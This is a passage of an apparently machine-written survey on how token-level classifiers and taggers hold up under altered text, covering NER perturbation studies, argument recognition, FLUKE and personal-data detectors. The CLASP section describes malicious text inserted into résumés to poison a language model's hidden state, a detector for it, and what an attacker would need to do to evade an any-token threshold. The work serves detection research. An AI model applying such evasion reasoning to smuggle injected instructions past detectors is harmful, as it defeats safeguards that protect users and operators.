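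| Test set | English news | English social media | English mixed | German news | German mixed | Hindi mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 60 | 81 | 83 | 70 | 62 |
| Names shuffled | 87 | 63 | 76 | 80 | 58 | 55 |
| Names from Faker | 84 | 64 | 79 | 81 | 55 | 61 |
| New context words | 84 | 58 | 75 | 78 | 53 | 52 |
| Shuffled names and new context | 82 | 53 | 77 | 75 | 50 | 48 |

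The dataset matters at least as much as the language. With both changes, German scores fell by 8 points on news and 20 on the mixed data. The English social media set, W-NUT 2017, became easier with new names, perhaps because its original names are unusual.

New context words did at least about as much damage as new names, whereas in OntoRock new names were far more damaging. Srinivasan and Vajjala didn't select names that models had already failed on, so their result supports the view that RockNER's selection caused much of the gap in OntoRock. Some of the context errors are debatable, though. In one cricket score, replacing the final full stop with a colon made a model change its label for "Victoria" from organisation to location, and the researchers accept that the original label was ambiguous.

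The type of error also varied. With both changes, the English news model lost 9 points of ordinary F1 but only 3 when the scorer ignored entity types, so most of its new errors were wrong entity types. In Hindi the losses were 14 and 12 points, so the model mostly failed to find the right boundaries. The German losses were in between, at 12 and 8. But the German and Hindi figures come from the mixed datasets, which have different entity types from the English news, so language may not be the cause of the difference.

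Training on altered sentences raised F1 on other altered sentences by 5 to 10 points. It also raised German F1 on the original news test set from 83 to 89, but that gain looks like the result of a data leak. Srinivasan and Vajjala made the extra training sentences by altering that same test set, so the training data included many test sentences with only a few words changed.

Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, compared two Polish systems, WiNER and Liner2. WiNER is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, while Liner2 is an older CRF that uses hand-built features, such as spelling patterns and word lists, instead of a neural encoder. Walkowiak ran two tests, replacing one name at a time with another of the same type in the first and one word near a name in the second. Walkowiak chose the words for the second test using each system's own output,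 so that test was only partly fixed.

| Dataset and system | F1, original | F1, new name | F1, new context word | Names missed entirely, new name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPWr (mixed genres), Liner2 | 86 | 76 | 84 | 22% |
| KPWr (mixed genres), WiNER | 89 | 71 | 85 | 9% |
| CEN (economic news), Liner2 | 88 | 76 | 86 | 24% |
| CEN (economic news), WiNER | 92 | 75 | 91 | 6% |

Walkowiak concludes that the CRF system is more robust. It lost less F1 when names changed, but WiNER missed far fewer names entirely, which matters more for anonymising documents, one of the applications Walkowiak mentions. The F1 scores are hard to interpret because they also count the labels of ordinary words. A drop of 10 to 18 points is surprisingly large when only one name per sentence has changed. Walkowiak doesn't explain how the labels stay aligned when the new name has more or fewer words than the old one,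 and misaligned labels would lower both systems' scores. The two systems also differ in almost everything, so the comparison can't show whether adding a CRF layer to a neural encoder helps.

New names and new context words generally lower F1 in English, German, Hindi and Polish. In Polish, new names lowered it by 10 to 18 points and new context words by at most 4, while in German and Hindi new context words lowered it at least as much as new names did. Part of this difference comes from the tests, because Walkowiak changed one context word at a time and Srinivasan and Vajjala changed up to three.

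### What a shared test makes comparable

Models' scores on the same fixed suite are directly comparable, but the suite doesn't search for any model's worst case. Srinivasan and Vajjala replaced CoNLL names once each, and F1 fell by 3 to 7 points. Dirkson and colleagues made up to 50 tries per name on the same dataset and fooled BERT on 97.5% of the names. The F1 drop is the better guide to performance on ordinary text with unfamiliar names, and the 97.5% success rate is the better guide to the threat from an attacker who can keep trying.

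Comparing scores from separate studies is harder. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, argues that each study writes its own code for edits such as "typos", and that small differences in that code make the scores incomparable. Tran doesn't measure how much the scores shift, but TextFlint shows how easily such differences arise. Its paper illustrates the part-of-speech edit by replacing a noun, while the code's documentation gives adjectives as the default. Liu and colleagues' SNIPS results are also ambiguous, because the main results give an F1 of 55.7 for "typos" and the appendix gives the same score for the edit that misspells only names.

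Tran's solution is a shared catalogue of 68 edits. Each call applies one edit. The same text, settings and random seed always produce the same result, except when the edit relies on a language model, as paraphrasing does.

The catalogue doesn't handle token labels. Its edits return only text, with no record of which new word corresponds to which old one. This is harmless when an edit only changes capitals, but other edits delete, split or join words. If one turns "from Oslo" into "fromOslo", someone has to decide how the tags O and B-LOC become a single tag. Eger and Benz left joined words out of Zéroe's tagging test because of this problem. Two studies could therefore score identical *perturber* output against different labels. Tran had a language model judge whether the edits preserved meaning, but a sentence can keep its meaning and still need new tags.

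For taggers, the more reliable solution is to publish the altered sentences together with their labels, as Srinivasan and Vajjala did.

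## Labelling tokens to judge a whole text: argument units and CLASP

Taggers and sentence classifiers are usually compared on different tasks, with different metrics and chance levels. One way to avoid this problem is to have both models make the same decision about the same text. A sentence classifier makes the decision directly, while a tagger labels each token and a simple rule combines those labels into one label for the whole text.

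*Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2022) compared the two approaches on sentences that may contain an argument about a topic such as gun control.

### From token labels to a sentence label

The sentences come from *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2019), which collected 8,000 of them on eight topics from a web crawl. Crowdworkers marked any stretch of words that gave a reason to support or oppose the topic. Tokens in a supporting stretch have the label PRO, those in an opposing stretch CON, and all others NON. Of the 8,000 sentences, 4,500 contain an argument.

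Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on token labels, with and without a CRF layer, and separately on one label per sentence. They derived the sentence label from the token labels:

- If every token is NON, the sentence is NON.
- If some tokens are PRO and none are CON, the sentence is PRO, and the reverse gives CON.
- If both occur, the sentence takes the more frequent of the two, with ties broken at random.

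The same rule turns the tagger's predictions into a label for the whole sentence. In "It has been argued that uniforms force conformity", the last three words are an argument against school uniforms. A tagger that labels only "conformity" as CON misses most of the argument but still classifies the sentence correctly. But if a sentence contains no argument, a single wrong PRO or CON label is enough for it to be classified as argumentative.

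Trautmann and colleagues had reported that token-based training is more robust when a system doesn't know where sentences begin and end. They joined the sentences on each topic and fed the models overlapping windows of 45 tokens. On unseen topics, the token-trained model found argument segments far better than the sentence-trained model, with an F1 of 53.8 against 15.4. But it did slightly worse when they scored one label per sentence, at 44.9 against 47.3. They had shown robustness only in locating arguments, which left open whether token labels also make the decision about a sentence more robust.

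### Rearranging the arguments

For their own tests, Kamp and colleagues merged PRO and CON, so the models only had to decide whether a sentence contains an argument. They trained on five topics and tested on two others, gun control and school uniforms. They built the test sentences by recombining segments from the dataset and checked them by hand.

| Test | Before | After | Contains an argument? |
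|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing phrase (200 sentences) | "Pro-abortion politicians think that", then an argument | "Pro-abortion politicians think that the debate has become very delicate" | yes → no |
| Added sentence (100) | "Uniforms force conformity" | "Uniforms force conformity, and besides, it's a great service for parents..." | yes → yes |
| Removed context (200) | "It has been argued that uniforms force conformity" | "Uniforms force conformity" | yes → yes |

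(The removed-context example is an illustration based on a sentence in the dataset.)

Phrases like "politicians think that" usually come before an argument, so a model trained on whole sentences may treat them as signs of an argument, whereas token labels mark them as NON. Kamp and colleagues expected all three changes to hurt the sentence-trained model more.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after each change, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

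| Trained on | Announcing phrase | Added sentence | Removed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels | 87.5 (1.8) → 83.2 (3.3) | 76.0 (3.5) → 83.0 (3.7) | 76.0 (2.2) → 68.3 (3.7) |
| Token labels, with CRF | 87.8 (2.1) → 85.6 (2.4) | 79.0 (1.5) → 76.0 (2.8) | 74.0 (3.6) → 67.2 (2.3) |
| Sentence labels | 83.5 (3.4) → 80.8 (5.3) | 63.8 (5.9) → 64.0 (6.4) | 65.2 (4.7) → 57.6 (3.4) |

Kamp and colleagues conclude that token-based models are generally more robust. The token-trained models were more accurate on every set of sentences, but their accuracy didn't consistently drop less. On announcing phrases, the model trained on token labels lost 4.3 points, the one with a CRF lost 2.2, and the sentence-trained model lost 2.7. With the context removed, they lost 7.7, 6.8 and 7.6 points respectively. The CRF model's advantage over the sentence-trained model in the two tests is 0.5 and 0.8 points,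 which is small compared with the variation between runs. The token-trained models' relative drops on removed context are smaller (10.1% and 9.2%, against 11.7%), but only because these models started from a higher accuracy.

The drop on announcing phrases is also a strange measure of robustness, because the correct answer changes. Accuracy before the change is the share of arguments the model recognises, and accuracy afterwards is the share of argument-free sentences it recognises. A model that guessed at random would show no drop. The average of the two accuracies is more informative. It is about 85% for the token-trained model, 87% with a CRF and 82% for the sentence-trained model.

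Some of the lead in accuracy may come from the way the token labels are combined. One PRO or CON token is enough to make the answer "argument", so a tagger is more likely to give that answer. Five of the six sets contain only sentences with arguments, so a model that always answered "argument" would score 100% on them. The token-trained models led by 9 to 19 points in the added-sentence and removed-context tests, but by only 2.4 and 4.8 points on the one set without arguments. They still led there, so a tendency to answer "argument" can't be the whole explanation.

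The sentence-trained model may also have been unusually weak. Its F1 for sentence labels was 56.6 on the ordinary test set for unseen topics, while Trautmann and colleagues had reached 60.2 with the same design. The token-trained model roughly matched its earlier score (60.4 against 59.8). On topics seen in training, all three versions scored about 71.

The added sentence produced the oddest result, a 7-point gain for the token-trained model without a CRF. Kamp and colleagues suspect that the model took "and besides," as a cue because it often appeared inside marked arguments in the training data. Another possible reason is that a longer sentence gives a tagger more chances to label some token as argumentative, which is the right answer in this test. That would fit the CRF model's 3-point loss, because Trautmann and colleagues found that a CRF produces fewer stray segments of one or two words.

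Kamp and colleagues also looked for kinds of sentences on which one approach does worse. They correlated whether a prediction was right with three properties of the sentence: its similarity to a training sentence with the same label, its similarity to one with the opposite label, and the share of its tokens that belong to an argument. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.05, with no clear difference between the models. A sentence classifier might overlook an argument that fills only a small part of a sentence, but such sentences were uncommon in this dataset, where about 70% of the tokens in argumentative sentences belong to arguments.

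### Do finer labels make a model more robust?

Token labels give a model more to learn from. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained token-level and document-level classifiers to find medical text, using labels from a weaker classifier. The token-level classifier outperformed the one that supplied its labels, while the document-level classifier did worse. This shows robustness to mistakes in the training labels, not to altered text.

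Evidence on altered text is mixed. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested models that select the relevant parts of a text, then judge the text from those parts alone. They added a misleading sentence to each text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. On beer reviews, one such model, SPECTRA, lost 5.7 points of accuracy, while an ordinary BERT classifier lost 34.3. But on hotel reviews, SPECTRA lost 43.2 points and BERT lost 20.2.

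The hotel task was to judge cleanliness, and a similar model nearly always selected "dirty" or "clean" even when the added sentence was about a car. Selecting words first protects the final decision only if it leaves out misleading words. On three other tasks, training the selector on sentences that people had marked as relevant made the losses larger, for example 8.8 points instead of 5.2 on fact-checking.

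### How token decisions add up

An any-token rule flags a text if the tagger flags at least one token. By the same formula as for several entities or redundant words in a sentence, a tagger that catches each of $n$ target tokens independently with probability $r$ catches at least one with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

With $n = 10$ and $r = 0.3$, this is 97%. The tagger misses most of the tokens but almost never misses the text.

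False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the tagger wrongly flags each of $m$ harmless tokens with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-f)^m$. At an error rate of one token in a thousand, a text of 1,268 tokens has a 72% chance of a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 12% would require an error rate of one in ten thousand.

### CLASP: better at files than at tokens

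*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector for text that poisons a language model's hidden state, the running memory that some models keep as they read. Its classifier is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rather than a fine-tuned language model. Mamba, a language model with this kind of memory, reads the text, and XGBoost labels each token as malicious or harmless from up to 409 numbers that summarise Mamba's internal activity at that token. The detector flags a file as malicious if any token scores above a threshold.

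Le Mercier and colleagues used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with malicious text inserted, and with harmless text inserted in the same places. They grouped the 15 malicious strings by structure into three groups of five. To test the detector on new attack patterns, they held back one string or one group from training. The F1 scores below are for the version of the detector that uses the 200 most informative numbers.

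| Held back from training | Token-level F1 | File-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 99.3 |
| One string (average of 15 tests) | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Group 1 | 78.2 | 94.3 |
| Group 2 | 80.7 | 98.3 |
| Group 3 | 78.7 | 82.2 |

For two of the groups, token-level F1 fell by 15 to 18 points while file-level F1 fell by at most 5. Judging by the published counts, malicious files contained about 20 malicious tokens on average. If the detector had only a 20% chance of catching each token, independently of the others, it would still flag 98.8% of the files.

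With group 3, both scores fell by about 17 points, and the detector caught only 83% of the malicious files. If it missed tokens independently of one another, it would miss this many files only if it caught about 8% of the tokens in a typical file. It more likely missed some strings entirely, in which case extra tokens don't help. The group also includes very short strings, which have few tokens to catch.

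The file-level results depend on a much stricter threshold than the token-level results. With nothing held back, the best threshold was 0.36 for tokens and 0.98 for files, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the token threshold, the reported precision and recall imply one false alarm per 4,900 harmless tokens. If these false alarms were spread evenly over files of 1,268 tokens, the detector would wrongly flag about 23% of harmless files. At the file threshold, it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of them.

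Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate could be a problem if attacks are rare. If one résumé in a thousand were malicious, a detector with this rate would produce about four false alarms for every attack it caught. The false alarms would probably also affect some applicants more than others, because many of the worst ones involved semicolons, dashes and the word "I". Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review flagged files.

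Performance on new attacks may be worse than the table suggests. Le Mercier and colleagues chose the best threshold for each experiment using its own test data, which nobody could do for an attack they hadn't seen. The tests that hold back one string also include files with the other 14, which raises the average. No test involved an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. Such an attacker would have to keep every malicious token below the threshold to evade an any-token rule, though under that rule one token above it is enough to cause a false alarm.

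### Other ways to combine the scores

The any-token rule is common in systems that check a language model's output as it is generated. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses it to compare several such systems. Averaging the scores of all tokens instead makes single false alarms less harmful but can hide a short malicious passage. Twenty tokens make up only 1.6% of an average résumé in Le Mercier and colleagues' data, so they would barely change its average score.

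*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares averaging with taking maximums in a detector of false answers from language models. The detector computes many features for each token, keeps the highest value of each feature across tokens, and makes one decision from those values. Taking maximums beat averaging in all twelve combinations of language model and question set.

Some methods compromise between the two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One design takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. A short harmful passage can still produce a high score, but a single odd token usually has less effect.

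The detector in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags a response only when two consecutive tokens are labelled unsafe. If errors were independent, this would cut the 72% chance of a false alarm in the earlier example to about 0.1%. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so their errors are probably correlated and the real benefit would be smaller. The rule also can't catch an attack that shows up in only one token.

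## One set of edits for four classification tasks: FLUKE

Tasks are also easier to compare when their models face the same edits. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied 17 kinds of small edit to NER and to three tasks with a single answer per text. In sentiment analysis, the model labels a film review as positive or negative. In coreference, it decides which of two people or groups a pronoun refers to. In dialogue contradiction, it decides whether the last line of a conversation contradicts the earlier ones. The NER sentences come from Wikipedia and are labelled with eight entity types.

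FLUKE first appeared in 2025. The 2026 revision added a new score, increased the number of models from six to eight, and added two more tasks for the prompted models, maths problems and instruction following.

### Edits written by a language model and checked by people

| Group | Kinds of edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | dated wording, geography, length | "Start" becomes "Commence" |
| Spelling conventions | spelling, capitalisation, punctuation | "animals" becomes "ANIMALS" |
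| Word formation | derived words, compounds | "tedious" becomes "dull" |
| Sentence structure | passive voice, grammatical roles, conjunctions | "Maria hired Anna" becomes "Anna was hired by Maria" |
| Meaning | concepts, negation | "Rice beat Texas" becomes "Rice did not beat Texas" |
| Discourse | linking words, words of appraisal | adding "miraculously" |
| Varieties | casual style, dialect | adding the Singaporean English particle "lah" |

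(The passive example is an illustration.)

Otmakhova and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the edits. Crowdworkers then checked every kind of edit except spelling, capitalisation and punctuation. They rejected many, keeping 93% of the style edits but only 50% of the edits to derived words. About 100 texts remained for each kind of edit in each task.

Some edits change the correct answer, so crowdworkers also relabelled those texts. In the 2025 version, a majority of annotators agreed on the new NER labels for only 59% to 67% of texts, compared with 79% to 91% in the other tasks. An NER annotator has to decide the type and both boundaries of every name, so annotators can disagree in more ways than when they choose between two answers. Some of the instability measured on relabelled NER sentences may therefore come from unreliable labels.

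### A score that counts improvements as instability

The 2026 version measures what Otmakhova and colleagues call unrobustness, $U$. Let $s(x_i)$ be the model's score on text $i$ and $s(x'_i)$ its score on the edited version. With $N$ texts,

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s(x'_i)-s(x_i)\right|.$$

For sentiment, coreference and dialogue, $s$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For NER, $s$ is the F1 score for the sentence. A lower $U$ means a more stable model.

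Suppose each kind of model processes four texts:

| Text | NER: F1 before → after | Sentiment: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% → 50% | right → wrong |
| 2 | 50% → 100% | wrong → right |
| 3 | 100% → 100% | right → right |
| 4 | 100% → 100% | right → right |
| Average score | 87.5% → 87.5% | 75% → 75% |
| $U$ | 25 | 50 |

Neither average changes, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison would make both models look perfectly robust. $U$ counts the second text as well as the first because a model that finds a name only after an irrelevant change was depending on something irrelevant. This matters for the geography edit, which moves a text to an under-represented part of the world. In the 2025 version, which reported gains and losses with their signs, BERT's NER performance rose on this edit. In the 2026 version, BERT's $U$ on this edit was 25.1, its highest for any edit.

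The score has two drawbacks. A tagger that never finds names has a $U$ of zero, so a low $U$ means little without the score on unedited text. Some edits may also make a text easier, but any resulting gains still count against the model in $U$. GPT-4o often did better at NER after an edit, and Otmakhova and colleagues suspect that rewriting the context made the untouched names stand out.

### Three fine-tuned taggers

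The fine-tuned models were BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which date from 2018 to 2020. The table gives $U$ on NER, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Edit | T5 | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 29.0 (23.6–34.5) | 27.6 (21.7–33.9) | 25.1 (19.6–30.9) |
| Dialect | 8.4 (5.8–11.4) | 7.4 (4.1–11.4) | 12.6 (8.5–17.3) |
| Grammatical roles | 10.5 (6.3–15.5) | 15.9 (10.4–21.8) | 8.0 (4.0–12.9) |
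| Punctuation | 4.9 (2.4–7.8) | 3.7 (1.3–6.8) | 6.5 (3.0–10.7) |
| Negation | 6.5 (3.7–9.9) | 5.2 (2.9–7.9) | 4.8 (2.2–8.0) |
| Spelling | 1.4 (0.5–2.5) | 2.5 (0.4–5.2) | 4.3 (1.6–7.7) |
| Capitalisation | 13.1 (8.5–18.2) | 19.3 (13.1–26.1) | 0.9 (0.1–1.8) |
| Average of all 17 | 8.3 (5.1–12.0) | 8.6 (5.1–12.6) | 7.4 (4.1–11.4) |

The averages are too close to rank the models, although the intervals in the last row are too wide. Their limits were calculated by averaging the 17 lower limits and the 17 upper limits. If the errors on different edits were independent, the interval for BERT's average would be about a quarter as wide, roughly 6.5 to 8.3. The errors are probably not fully independent, so the right width is between these two.

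The averages also include two doubtful rows, style and length. Each fine-tuned model has the same score and interval in both, which looks like a copying mistake. Leaving out both rows lowers the averages to 7.7 for T5, 8.1 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for BERT, but doesn't change the order of the models.

BERT's capitalisation score, a $U$ of 0.9, is a bigger problem. It is hard to reconcile with the 2025 version, in which capitalisation hurt BERT's NER performance more than any other edit. Both versions list the same BERT, which distinguishes capitals from small letters. The score is close to what one would expect from the other common BERT, which converts all text to lower case before processing it. If BERT's true score were about 13, like T5's, its average would rise to 8.2 and its lead would almost disappear.

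GPT-2's 19.3 for capitalisation is the highest of any model, possibly because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for a word contains nothing about the words that follow. In one of the edited sentences, "Pune lost... after amrinder came on", a GPT-2 tagger has to label "amrinder" before it reaches "came on". With less context, it may rely more on the capital letter. This limitation is specific to tagging, since a GPT-2 sentence classifier can predict its label from the last word, after reading the whole text.

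### Capitals matter for names, negation for the other tasks

The next table gives $U$ averaged over all eight models, fine-tuned and prompted.

| Edit | NER | Sentiment | Coreference | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Spelling | 5.0 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 19.1 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Passive voice | 7.7 | 6.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 |
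| Words of appraisal | 5.4 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Geography | 25.8 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| Average of all 17 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 7.8 |

The last row doesn't rank the tasks by robustness. One changed answer adds 100 points to a sentiment model's sum, while losing one of several names in a sentence adds much less to a tagger's. A tagger has more labels that can change, though. Models that ignore the text would also get different values of $U$, about 50 for a sentiment model that flipped a coin for every review and zero for a tagger that always answered O.

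Comparing each edit with the average for the same task avoids most of this problem. By this measure, capitalisation affects NER more than the other tasks, while negation affects it less. Capitalisation has 1.4 times the average effect on NER, 0.7 times on coreference, and 0.4 times on sentiment and dialogue. Negation has 0.9 times the average effect on NER and 2.2 to 3.8 times on the other tasks.

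Negation affects the tasks differently because it changes the correct answer more often in some than in others. "Rice did not beat Texas" mentions the same two teams as "Rice beat Texas", so the NER labels don't change. In the other tasks, annotators gave a new label to 53% of the negated reviews, 49% of the coreference texts and 41% of the dialogues. A model that labeled every original text correctly and kept the same labels after negation would therefore have a $U$ of 53, 49 or 41, respectively. The actual averages were 19.1, 24.4 and 30.0. By this measure, the models handled negation fairly well in reviews and came closest to ignoring it in dialogues.

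Capital letters, by contrast, are a useful clue to names in English. The models in the 2025 version mislabeled "ANIMALS" as a name and missed "amrinder" in small letters. They also missed names when two words were joined, as in "DivineStyler". A tagger that processes chat messages or speech transcripts can't rely on capitals, but ignoring them may do little harm. On TextFlint's unaltered news text, the version of BERT that ignores capitals scored only one point below the version that reads them.

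Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent edits, such as changes of style or sentence structure, do more damage than misspellings. Part of the difference comes from the size of the edits. A spelling edit in FLUKE is minimal, while a change of style or dialect can affect much of the sentence. In Zéroe, where the heaviest attacks damaged most of the words, misspellings alone ruined a tagger's accuracy.

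### Prompted models, and why the reasoning models look unstable

FLUKE also tested five prompted language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 from 2025. Their makers have since released newer generations, so the scores below are for older models. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

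| Model | NER | Sentiment | Coreference | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 7.4 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 8.6 | 7.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 8.3 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

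On NER, the three older prompted models were about as stable as the fine-tuned ones or slightly more so. This is consistent with Noise-LLM, where a specialised slot-filling model beat ChatGPT, because Noise-LLM compared the models' scores, while $U$ measures only how much scores change.

GPT-5 was the most stable model on sentiment and coreference but the second least stable on NER, where only DeepSeek R1 did worse. Random variation in their answers is one likely reason for the poor NER results. Otmakhova and colleagues ran the other prompted models at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly repeatable. The reasoning models ran at their default temperature of 1, so they could give different answers to the same text. $U$ counts every such difference as a failure of robustness.

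The scores for single edits fit this explanation. On NER, every other model had at least one edit with a $U$ of 2.2 or less. GPT-5 never went below 6.3 and R1 never below 8.2, even for edits as slight as a new linking word. Scores this high on every edit look more like background noise than sensitivity to particular changes. An NER answer is a list of names with types and boundaries, so it can vary in many ways. The noise would show less in a task with two possible answers, where the model can vary its reasoning and still reach the same one. GPT-5 had a $U$ of zero for three of the sentiment edits, including spelling and capitalisation. Running each unaltered sentence twice would measure the noise directly.

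Telling GPT-5 which kind of edit had been made to the text lowered its average $U$ on NER by 1.9 points, to about BERT's level. The hint helped with 12 of the 17 edits. It made almost no difference on sentiment, and it raised $U$ by 1.5 on the instruction-following task because GPT-5 sometimes treated the hint as another instruction.

### GPT-2 ranks last here and first in an earlier study

Among the fine-tuned models, GPT-2 was the least stable on NER, sentiment and coreference, and nearly tied with BERT for last place on dialogue. However, *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) had earlier compared the same three models and ranked GPT-2 as the most robust, followed by T5 and then BERT. It tested them on GLUE, using no token-level tasks, with eight edits that included deleting nouns, swapping words and changing letters.

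The two studies share one dataset, the film reviews of SST-2, and their results on it barely differ. Neerudu and colleagues divided each model's score on edited text by its score on clean text. Averaged over the eight edits, all three models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on the reviews, and GPT-2's lead came from other tasks.

Some of that lead comes from the measure. GPT-2 had the lowest clean score on eight of nine GLUE tasks, and a model's score can't drop much if it starts close to the level of guessing. On RTE, an inference task with two possible answers, GPT-2 got 56.7% right before any edit and BERT got 64.1%. If both had fallen to 50%, GPT-2 would have kept 88% of its clean score and BERT only 78%.

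One of the largest differences between models in the study was on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. With letters changed, GPT-2 kept 97% of its clean accuracy and BERT kept 43%, which left BERT at about 36% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. About a third of the pairs in MRPC are not paraphrases, so BERT was probably answering "not a paraphrase" almost every time. This is still a failure, but it may reflect a shift towards one answer more than a lost ability to compare the sentences.

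When Neerudu and colleagues deleted all nouns, BERT kept 83% of its clean accuracy on MNLI, a large inference dataset with three possible answers, and 84% on RTE. On the corrected scale $r$ used for Zéroe, those figures fall to about 72% and 27%.

### Is the model stable, or is the dataset easy?

A model that still answers correctly when its input has no nouns may not have needed them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis investigated this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), using eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders. They compared MNLI with ANLI, an inference dataset that uses the same three labels but was written to fool strong models.

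With nouns removed, every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The same model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the dataset. Size made little difference. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

Models could have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public training data and found no sign that a model did better on damaged items whose source text it had seen. The other possibility is that MNLI contains shortcuts. Its writers often used words like "not" and "never" in contradictions, so a model can guess the label from the second sentence alone. These words remain when the nouns are removed.

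To tell the explanations apart, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new test items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. The main comparison used 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 that avoided the best-known cues. The table shows how much of their above-chance performance the models kept, as a range across models.

| What remains of the text | MNLI-style items | Items without the cues |
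|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others when the nouns were removed, so memorisation can't explain the advantage. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style items. This reversal is strong evidence that the models use shortcuts, but usually only one volunteer had labelled each item, and the items without cues also had longer second sentences.

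Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, was the only model to depart from the pattern on MNLI and ANLI, keeping 43% of its performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. That result comes from 400 items per task and from raw accuracy, which can mislead on damaged text. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items after the nouns were removed. It kept 22% of its performance as measured by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for its preference for one answer.

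Stability means something different in FLUKE, because people can still label most of its edited texts. A good model should be stable on those texts, while a model that stays accurate on text people can't interpret is probably using a shortcut. But a low $U$ can also mean that the edit didn't change the clue the model uses. Negation leaves a name and its capital letter intact, so a tagger that relied only on those would pass that test. Changing the capitals removes the capital-letter clue, and OntoRock's replacement names remove the familiar name.

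Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only sentence-level tasks, so their explanation for MNLI is just a plausible guess for NER. German text would offer a way to check it, because German capitalises all nouns, so a capital letter is a much weaker clue that a word is a name. If taggers are sensitive to capitals mainly because capitals are such a good clue in English datasets, the same model fine-tuned on German should lose less performance when the capitals change.

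## Detectors of personal data in 2026: OpenAI Privacy Filter and its rivals

Companies use detectors to remove personal data from emails, support chats and medical notes before they store the text or send it to another firm's language model. To decide which words to hide, the detector gives every token a label, such as name, address or account number. One wrong label can expose someone. If the detector hides "Maria" but leaves "Lopez" in a letter that also names her employer, a reader might work out who she is. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026), a test of redaction on page images, also treats case and customer numbers as identifying, because people with access to the right records can look them up.

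In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run on a laptop. In the announcement's example, it masks the names, email address and phone number in a work email. It also masks a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone. Masking the date withholds some information from the reader, but if the filter misses a name, the disclosure may be impossible to undo.

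### A language model converted into a tagger

Privacy Filter began as a language model that reads from left to right and predicts the next token. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced the output layer with one that scores labels and let each token draw on the text to both its left and its right. OpenAI then trained the model on labelled examples. The converted model can use the text after a word to label it, which the GPT-2 tagger in FLUKE could not do. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token.

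In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw directly on the 128 tokens to either side. Information can therefore travel at most $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ tokens, although the model accepts texts of up to 128,000. This may contribute to a weakness that de Bourcy and colleagues found. When a text announces that "marigold" will stand for an account number, the later the number appears, the less likely the model is to find it. They attribute this to a shortage of such examples in training, but more examples could not help when the announcement is more than 1,024 tokens from the number.

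The model has eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It uses BIOES tags, which extend BIO with E for the last token of an item and S for a single-token item. With four tags per category, plus O, it has 33 output classes.

### How Viterbi decoding enforces valid labels

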